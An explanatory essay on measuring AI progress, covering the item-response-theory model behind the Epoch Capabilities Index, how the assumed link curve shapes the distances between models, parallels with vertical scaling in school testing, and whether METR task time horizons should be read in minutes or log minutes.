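The ECI uses a version of item response theory to combine easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. The distances between models on that scale depend on the curve assumed for each benchmark.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the original model. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

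score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty (not to be confused with D, the size of a jump). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. If every slope were 1, this would be the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

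The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores, without using release dates or amounts of computing power.

For example, suppose models 1, 2 and 3 score 12%, 50% and 88% on an older benchmark, and models 2, 3 and 4 get the same three scores on a newer, harder one. Let the older benchmark have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

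- On the older benchmark, the log-odds of the three scores are about −2, 0 and 2, so models 1, 2 and 3 have capabilities of −2, 0 and 2.
- On the newer benchmark, models 2 and 3 have log-odds of −2 and 0. Two units of capability add two units of log-odds, so the slope is 1. Model 3 scores 50%, so the difficulty is 2.
- Model 4 has log-odds of 2 on the newer benchmark, so its capability is 4.

Model 4 can be placed on the scale without a score on the older benchmark because models 2 and 3 have scores on both. If only one model had scores on both, the fit could not have determined the newer benchmark's slope, and model 4 could have been almost any distance above model 3.

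### Why renumbering GPT-5 changes no jump

The fit leaves two things undetermined. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves C_m − D_b unchanged, and so leaves every predicted score unchanged. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by a constant k, and multiplying all slopes by k, does too:

kα_b(C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

This is why the researchers count 253 parameters. There are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or 255 values in all, but the researchers fixed two of them to set the scale's zero and unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

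On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. To turn those into 150 and 130, we multiply every capability by about 23.8 and add about 87. This rescaling is linear, so every D stays the same. For example, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and o1-mini at 2.16. The old rate is 0.21 units in 1.27 years, and o1-mini's step of 0.35 units equals 2.1 years of progress at that rate, which gives a D of 1.9 years. After the rescaling, GPT-4 is at 125.0 and o1-mini at 138.3, and D is still 1.9 years.

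Epoch AI's more recent figures for these models were 126.2 and 136.6, which gave a D of 2.0 years. They differ from the earlier ones because the index has new data and a new fitting method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version keeps the logistic curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter. It sets the zero point by making the difficulties sum to zero and the unit by making the slopes multiply to one, then converts the results to the familiar scale.

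### The curve sets the distances

Once we assume a logistic curve, we can only shift or stretch the scale, so the choice of curve determines which gains are equal. As Gregory Lewis explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88% is about two units above. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore twice the step from 27% to 50%. With a bell-curve link it would be 1.9 times as large, and with a straight line 1.65 times.

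The Rosetta Stone paper assumes that scores rise roughly linearly with capability unless a benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and it uses the logistic curve as a smooth version of this. Between 20% and 80%, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, since its steepest slope there is only about 1.6 times its shallowest, but it diverges from the line towards 0% and 100%. The current ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, which makes the index less dependent on those extremes.

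The researchers also fitted a "clipped linear" link, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

| Link | R² | Mean squared error | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.8641 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Clipped linear | 0.8683 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains, is slightly better for the straight line, while the AIC, another measure of fit, is better for the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues concluded that both performed similarly well. The mean squared errors correspond to typical misses of 9.9 and 9.7 percentage points, which are too large to tell from the data which curve is right.

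Both of these curves are symmetric, approaching 100% the same way they leave 0%. An asymmetric curve can make a much bigger difference. The log-log curve, exp(−e^(−x)), leaves 0% abruptly and approaches 100% slowly. The table applies it to the four models from before and adds the scores that the logistic fit predicts for the two tests they did not take.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
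|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on older benchmark | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Score on newer benchmark | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Capability, logistic curve | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Capability, log-log curve | −2 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

The log-log fit reproduces all eight scores to within one percentage point, but it makes each gap between successive models about 1.5 times the one before. This happens because the fit stretches the top half of each benchmark, and the top half of the older benchmark sets the unit for the bottom half of the newer one. If the models came out a year apart, model 4 would have a D of zero on the logistic scale and 0.8 years on the log-log scale. If more benchmarks were joined in the same way, progress that is steady on the logistic scale would be exponential on the log-log scale.

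Real data might rule out such a curve, since they include hundreds of scores and the benchmarks overlap in more complicated ways. But the comparison with a clipped linear link doesn't rule it out, because that link also gives equal gaps in this example.

### Was GPT-5 a bigger step than GPT-4?

The Rosetta Stone researchers were surprised by a result they found when they extended their data to before 2023. GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62, and GPT-5 had 2.61. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (0.99) is thus 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (0.61), yet many people had been less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4.

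Ho and colleagues offered two possible explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users may have experienced the second gap as a series of smaller steps. The estimates for early models are also unreliable because they rest on few scores.

Lewis offers a third explanation, which is that the gaps come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. The ECI now starts at about GPT-4, which Lewis takes as a sign that Epoch AI preferred the explanation about sparse data. Leaving out the earlier models also makes a mismatch harder to notice, because few people have strong feelings about whether o1 was halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

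Even a mild transformation can make the two gaps almost equal. The natural logarithms of the three capabilities are 0.01, 0.48 and 0.96. There is no special reason to think the logarithm is right here, since the scale's zero is only WinoGrande's difficulty.

Users' impressions could also differ from the ECI even if its intervals were perfectly sound. Consider two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3 on the original scale:

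| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks (difficulty 1.3) | 30% | 72% | 98% |
| Harder tasks (difficulty 2.5) | 1% | 7% | 58% |

Someone who mostly used AI for the easier tasks would have found GPT-4 a bigger improvement than GPT-5, while someone with the harder tasks would have found GPT-4 nearly useless and GPT-5 a breakthrough. Most users may have had easier tasks, so the popular impression of GPT-5 is weak evidence against the scale.

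### What if every benchmark has its own curve?

Lewis's main criticism concerns a different assumption. Replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one for all benchmarks would probably change small details, such as the distance between two neighbouring models, but not the overall picture. Lewis notes, for example, that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the scores.

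That is reassuring about the overall picture but not about jumps, because a correlation depends on all the models, while D depends on a few gaps. Among the seven frontier models from GPT-4 to o1 in the table at the start, the correlation between ECI and rank is 0.90, yet o1-mini's D is 2.0 years in ECI points and about one month in ranks.

Lewis worries about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. In the four-model example, suppose the older benchmark has a logistic curve but the newer one may have a lopsided one. The older benchmark still puts models 2 and 3 two units apart. But model 4 was tested only on the newer benchmark, so its distance from model 3 depends on that benchmark's curve. That distance is 2 units with a logistic curve, 3.0 with the log-log curve, and 1.3 with the mirror image of the log-log curve. All three curves fit the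 six real scores perfectly.

If each benchmark can have any rising curve at all, only the order of the models is left. To see why, let g_b be the curve of benchmark b, so that model m scores g_b(C_m). Choose any order-preserving transformation f, and replace every capability C_m with f(C_m). Then replace every curve g_b(x) with g_b(f⁻¹(x)), where f⁻¹ undoes f. The new curves still rise, and each predicted score is

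g_b(f⁻¹(f(C_m))) = g_b(C_m)

which is the same as before. No set of benchmark scores, however large, could tell the two versions apart. If all the curves have to be logistic, the trick works only when f is linear. So the shared curve is what turns the ECI from an ordinal scale into an interval scale.

Mokken scaling is a type of item response theory that drops the shared curve. It assumes that more able test-takers are more likely to answer each question correctly, without specifying how much more likely. Lewis sees a trade-off between strict assumptions, such as those of the Rasch model, and looser ones. Researchers who make strict assumptions can get true intervals, but only for the ability to answer the particular questions on the test, while those who make looser assumptions can use any benchmark but lose the intervals. The ECI's assumptions fall somewhere in between, and Lewis thinks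 it has both problems.

### Are the curves really the same?

Lewis doubts that scores on chess, science and coding tests would all relate to general capability in the same way. In Epoch AI's plots of benchmark scores against the ECI, some curves look more S-shaped than others, though the data are too noisy to identify their exact shapes.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the ECI has real intervals. It uses each benchmark's average score, and an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic. Suppose every question on a benchmark has a logistic curve with a slope of 2, but half of the questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3. A model that improves from −1 to 1 gains less than 2 percentage points, because it already solves nearly all of the easy half and still fails nearly all of the hard half. A model that improves from 2 to 4 gains 38 points. Fitting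 a single logistic curve to the average scores would misjudge both improvements. If the difficulties are spread more evenly, the average curve can be close to logistic, so the size of the error depends on which questions the test designers choose.

Those choices depend on the models. Designers want benchmarks that separate the current best models, and they retire ones that don't. Lewis imagines a case in which AI progress is slowing, while each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range of ability. Scores could then keep rising at the old pace. The ECI can in principle detect this because it estimates each benchmark's slope, but that ability depends on the shared curve.

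*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, gives reasons to doubt that averaging over more benchmarks cancels out their separate distortions, because benchmarks resemble each other and their designers share the same habits. If 20 benchmarks show the same trend, they might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly all scores were still close to zero. They add that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its estimated capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at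 working out where a photograph was taken.

### How to test the intervals

A reader who commented on Lewis's essay asked what evidence would count for or against the criticism, and suggested three checks on whether AI progress has really sped up. Researchers could refit the index with other common link functions, score each model only on benchmarks released before it, or let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

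Lewis expected the speed-up to remain under a different link and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. Lewis would not be convinced that the intervals were real if the speed-up remained, but its disappearance under another common link would be much stronger evidence against them. Lewis also proposed simulating data with slightly different curves for different benchmarks. It would be a serious problem for the ECI if small differences created a large false acceleration, but the criticism would matter less if this took differences far greater than any seen in real benchmarks.

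The model itself implies another test. Taking the log-odds of both sides of its equation gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = α_b·C_m − α_b·D_b

For any one benchmark, α_b and D_b are constants, so the log-odds of the scores are a linear rescaling of capability. Every benchmark should therefore give the same D for the same models, apart from noise. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with equal difficulties but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks) and 0.21 for ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles). Five more ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. But a model whose lead in log-odds is twice another's on WeirdML should also have twice the lead on ARC-AGI.

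This is Regnault's test of thermometers applied to benchmarks. If benchmarks regularly gave different results for which gaps were larger, either their curves would differ or the models would have more than one kind of ability. Consistent results would be good evidence that the benchmarks share a curve, but weaker evidence that the curve is logistic. In the four-model example, the log-log fit also uses a single curve for both benchmarks, and its predictions differ from the logistic fit's by less than a point.

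Refitting the index without some of the benchmarks is a weaker test. Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, choosing the benchmarks at random, and found a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set. The average rate therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But every refit used the same logistic curve, so any distortion from the curve would affect them all.

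### Is it enough that the index predicts well?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also says that the slope of an ECI trend is meaningless in itself, but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. The claim about changes in slope requires the ECI to have real intervals, and Lewis calls it malformed, like asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 115 is twice the step from 130 to 145.

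The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another thought the demand for a true scale was too strict, arguing that it isn't obvious that even equal steps on the Kelvin scale are equal in every sense that matters, since a one-degree change is much harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists and engineers instead choose the outcomes they need, build a model that predicts them from what they can measure, and keep checking that model.

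By that standard, the ECI does fairly well. In the original paper, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. A model's capability also predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. A commenter on another copy of Lewis's essay cited the link with time horizons as partial validation of the index. Lewis agreed that such correlations support a general sense of "more capable", but thought they were better evidence of the order of models than of the sizes of the gaps between them.

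The proof above supports Lewis on this point. If we transform all the capabilities and adjust the curves to match, every predicted benchmark score stays the same, so accurate predictions can't show that the intervals are right. The correlation with time horizons has a similar limit. It shows that the index rises in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, but we still have to decide whether capability itself grows like the time horizon or like its logarithm.

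Forecasts over time are different, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked for a counterexample in which someone straightened a trend with a simple transformation and it later stopped being straight. If trends in the ECI keep predicting future ECI scores, forecasters have a practical reason to use that scale, although a straight trend doesn't show that capability itself grew steadily.

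### The precedent in school testing

Schools have faced the same problem for decades. A seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old can't usefully take the same maths test, so test designers give overlapping tests to neighbouring grades and join them into one scale. This is called vertical scaling, and Lewis considers it the closest human equivalent of the ECI. The differences between pupils can appear to grow or shrink as they get older, depending on the method used, and there is little evidence to show which is right.

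One older method reports "grade equivalents", in which a pupil who does as well as the average fifth-grader scores 5. The educational testing expert Wendy Yen pointed out in 1986 that differences in grade equivalents must widen if pupils learn more slowly as they get older while the spread of ability within each grade stays the same.

For example, suppose that average ability rises by one unit between grades 1 and 2, between grades 2 and 4, and between grades 4 and 8. In every grade, a strong pupil is half a unit above average and a weak pupil half a unit below. The gap between them is always one unit, but in grade equivalents it is 1.4 grades in grade 2, 2.8 in grade 4 and 5.7 in grade 8. Describing an AI model as "a year behind the frontier" uses the same kind of unit, so a constant gap in capability would appear to widen if progress at the frontier slowed down.

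Item response theory sometimes gave the opposite result. When researchers applied it to tests that covered a wide range of difficulty, the spread of abilities often shrank on the harder tests. One proposed explanation was that harder questions draw on several skills at once, which a statistical model with a single ability can't represent. Simulations of such questions reproduced the shrinkage. Harder AI benchmarks might have the same effect, since many combine reasoning, coding and tool use.

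These choices can change whether a gap between social groups appears to grow or shrink. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied reading scores in two large American surveys, applying transformations that kept the children in the same order. Plausible transformations turned a growing gap between black and white children into a shrinking one in one survey, and greatly reduced the gap's growth in the early school years in the other.

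When the economists allowed any order-preserving transformation, the data placed almost no limits on the result. As Bond and Lang later summarized, the gap could have started small and declined, or started at zero and grown. This finding from school data parallels the proof that any rising series can be made straight or given a jump of any size.

*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2012) examines the same problem in "value-added" ratings, which compare how much pupils' scores improve. It argues that item response theory doesn't guarantee an interval scale, because the conditions for one are hard to confirm. Even when a test meets them, the scale may not represent the kind of achievement people care about. The value-added estimates changed when the study used methods based only on the order of the scores.

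Bond and Lang tried to solve the problem by replacing test points with a unit that has meaning outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), they converted each score into the amount of education that children with that score went on to get. On this scale, they found no racial component in how the Black-White gap changed over the first eight years of school, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap. They attributed the growing gap in earlier studies mainly to measurement error in the youngest grades. The new scale has real intervals, but they measure expected education, which depends on more than how well a child reads.

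AI researchers can test old models on new benchmarks if the developers have kept those models available. Schools can't do the equivalent, because a twelve-year-old can't take a new test as a seven-year-old. More results from old models would make the ECI less dependent on long chains of overlapping tests. Results on the hardest benchmarks would add little, because the old models would all score close to zero.

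## Are task time horizons a better ruler?

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. METR measures time horizons in human working time, which gives forecasters a familiar unit and a true zero. Forecasters still have to decide whether two gains are equal when they add the same number of minutes or when they multiply the time horizon by the same factor, as on a logarithmic scale.

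### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

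AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are fitted for each agent. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of 30-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios for real models.

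GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies among tasks of around that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds at about a third of them, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

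Minutes are a ratio scale of human working time, so a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task. But a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

The scale also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If one group took exactly ten times as long as another on every task, using the slower group's times would make every horizon ten times as long but leave every D unchanged, whether calculated in minutes or in logarithms. D could change only if the factor varied with the length of the task.

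*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28% and another's by 47%, the gap between them would change by only 0.2 doublings, or less than a month of progress at recent rates. The analysis could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time.

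### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR estimated their task time horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that if capability is linear in minutes, this 426-minute increase was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

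The step from 293 to 719 is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that much progress would take about five months, but it took a little over two.

The table gives D on both scales, with the earlier trend starting at either GPT-2 (a two-second horizon) or GPT-4 (a four-minute horizon).

| Start of the trend | D in minutes | D in log minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 9.7 years | 5.6 months |
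| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 years | 4.4 months |

Here is the working for the second row. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 289 minutes in 2.70 years, or 107 minutes a year. The next 426 minutes are worth 4.0 years at that rate, and subtracting the 0.20 years that passed leaves 3.8. In doublings, the earlier gain is 6.2, or 2.3 a year. The step of 1.3 is then worth 0.56 years, and D is 0.36 years. (METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out between the two Claude models. Counting it as a separate record would split the step and make D smaller on both scales.)

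AI Impacts' rules favour the second column, because horizons have grown by a roughly constant percentage. Unlike the ECI, horizons also have a true zero, so an exponential D doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

When time horizons are measured in minutes, steps larger than all previous progress are common. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had horizons of 2, 9 and 36 seconds, and GPT-4 reached about four minutes, so each gain was larger than all the progress before it. This happens whenever a step more than doubles the horizon. If a horizon starts near zero and doubles at a steady pace, each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress. On this scale, the D of each doubling therefore grows as the history gets longer, even though the pace of doubling stays the same.

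The figure for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its fitting method. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer estimate of about 12 hours. If the trend starts at GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 is fixed at 293 minutes, D ranges across that interval from two months late to 1.4 years early on the log scale, and from roughly zero to 34 years early on a linear scale in minutes. These ranges are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the step, because errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction. For instance, an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens them all.

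### Minutes or log minutes?

One argument for logarithms is that human completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This pattern arises when many factors multiply the time a job takes, because the logarithms of those factors add up. For example, someone who doesn't know a piece of software might take three times as long as an expert, on both short and long jobs. The geometric mean, which METR uses, suits lognormal times well.

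This is a good reason to use logarithms when averaging people's times, but it has little bearing on AI. A stronger argument is the one that supports log-odds in the Rasch model. If two agents have the same slope β and one has twice the other's horizon, its log-odds of success are higher by the same amount on every task, whether the task takes a minute or a day.

Employers buy labour by the hour, which is the case for measuring horizons in minutes. At $100 an hour, paying a person to do a task at Opus 4.5's horizon costs about $490, and one at Opus 4.6's horizon costs about $1,200. For a business that can always find longer jobs to hand over to AI, the number of extra minutes matters most.

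The amount of labour a longer time horizon covers depends on how a firm's work is divided into tasks. Suppose a firm pays for 1,000 hours of work a year in tasks of one to two hours, another 1,000 in tasks of two to four hours, and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then covers another 1,000 paid hours, so the firm should prefer a log scale. If it instead paid for 1,000 hours in tasks of one to two hours, another 1,000 in tasks of two to three hours, and so on, it should prefer a linear scale in minutes.

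The price of labour is also a poor guide to difficulty. METR doesn't count solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on the problems separately. The problems would cost as much as a single 1,000-hour project, but a model with a one-hour horizon could solve about half of them.

Both scales may fail for much stronger systems. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon. If a finite improvement took a model from month-long tasks to tasks of any length, the jump would be infinite in both minutes and log minutes.

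### The ECI and time horizons as one picture

The choice between minutes and their logarithm also explains most of the difference between charts of the ECI and charts of time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that converts capability C, on the index's original scale, into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

If C rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year, and doubles about every four months. Each doubling requires C to rise by 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the current ECI scale. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more minutes to the horizon than all earlier progress combined, but by this formula it corresponds to about six ECI points.

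Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(horizon) = 3.69·C − 4.58, which is a linear rescaling of C. If the formula were exact, every model would have the same D in ECI points as in log minutes. It isn't exact, as its R² of 0.85 indicates:

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
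| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula fits well over the whole range but less well over individual gaps. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, it predicts 2.3 doublings of the time horizon, while METR's estimates give 1.2. An analyst could therefore find the same long-run trend in both indices and still get quite different values of D for a particular model.

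Lewis finds that in METR's data, a model's time horizon is close to an exponential function of its total score on the tasks, so the logarithm of the horizon is close to a linear rescaling of the raw score.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a test has tasks spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from one second to 18 hours, and a model's success rate falls from near 100% to near 0% around its horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, the model completes about another sixteenth of the tasks. Scores of 25%, 50% and 75% then correspond to horizons of about 16 seconds, 4 minutes and 68 minutes, so each 25-point gain means a horizon 16 times as long.

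The log horizon adds something to a raw score if METR changes the mix of tasks. Adding a hundred easy tasks would raise every model's raw score, but if the logistic curve fits well, the horizons would stay about the same.

### Does difficulty for AI follow the logarithm of human time?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible rising curve whose shape they estimated from the data.

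The curve was close to straight, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A model whose ability rises steadily would move quickly through the flat stretch, so its horizon would seem to jump. The models most affected are those of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is well above the flat stretch.

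The same statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score, as the Rasch model does. After a linear rescaling, those scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have inadvertently measured this ability and not, strictly speaking, a time horizon. This gives some support to calculating D from log horizons, because the intervals on METR's log scale are nearly the same as those of a Rasch-type model. They therefore have the same justification and the same dependence on a logistic curve.

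Human time predicts difficulty less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship, one for questions about videos and the other for a broad range of paid work. Ord similarly notes that some spatial puzzles are quick and easy for people but hard for AI models, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task difficulty from AI models' results and calibrating it to human completion times, so that researchers could predict the times for a new benchmark without running a new human study. This would make horizons cheaper to calculate for other kinds of work. But a horizon built on predicted times can't be independent evidence that difficulty for AI follows human time, because the prediction already assumes a relationship between them.

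### The plateau that didn't arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow, on 6 June 2025.

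Ge and colleagues' result depended on their choice of scale. They fitted their curve by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR uses log minutes. In minutes, missing GPT-4's horizon by half adds 4 to the total error, while missing GPT-5's by a tenth adds about 190, so the newest few models determine nearly the whole shape of the curve. In log minutes, the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

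A logistic curve for time horizons has an inflection point only when the horizon is plotted in minutes on a linear scale. On a log scale, the same curve bends downward throughout, because its percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − σ(x), which falls from the start and is down to half its initial value by the linear plot's inflection point.

Its ceiling, however, can be tested on any scale, because a claim that no model will pass a certain level depends only on the order of the models' scores. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, and the curve fitted the data closely, so the ceiling can't have been much above 275 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of 293 minutes. METR had published an estimate for it in December 2025, several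 weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper. The day after they posted it, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than twice the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies an S-shaped curve for basic language ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast was similar to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off, unless another breakthrough occurred. The exception for a breakthrough makes the forecast hard to refute, but horizons have kept growing exponentially since then. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison of errors was unfair to METR's curve, and they presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

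### Where horizons stand now

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes. But METR has added much longer tasks since it measured Opus 4.6, so the change of test could explain part of that difference.

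The new tests also include work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon for software can therefore mislead readers about what a model can do with a week of less clearly defined work.

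METR had run short of hard tasks well before the update. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

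Calibrating longer tasks takes many hours of expert work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task requires about 160 hours. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, enough for only about 16 tasks of that length. Many of the attempts would also fail. In that paper's two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. When METR can't get enough successful attempts, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for many of the 29% of tasks in the later set that had no valid timings.

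## What can be concluded when the right scale is unknown?

Nobody has shown that equal steps on a benchmark index, or equal doublings of a time horizon, are equal gains in capability. Even so, some claims about progress hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order.

| Claim | Why it survives any monotone transformation |
|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another | Keeping the order is what makes a transformation monotone |
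| Two models tie, or the best score stalls for a year | Equal scores stay equal |
| A new record arrived on a certain date | A model that beats all earlier models on one scale beats them on every scale |
| One developer reached a given level eight months after another | The lag is the difference between two dates |
| Rivals took five months to match a new model | This is also a difference between two dates |
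| An older method needs 100 times the compute to match a new one | Two scores that are equal on one scale are equal on all of them |
| This year's median model beats last year's | The middle model stays in the middle |

We can describe a jump without choosing a scale by measuring it in time. Suppose rivals usually take about five months to match a new record but took 15 months to match one particular model. That model's lead lasted three times as long as usual, whatever the scale. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) calls the time between two series reaching the same level the "S-time-distance" and recommends it as a complement to existing ways of comparing them.

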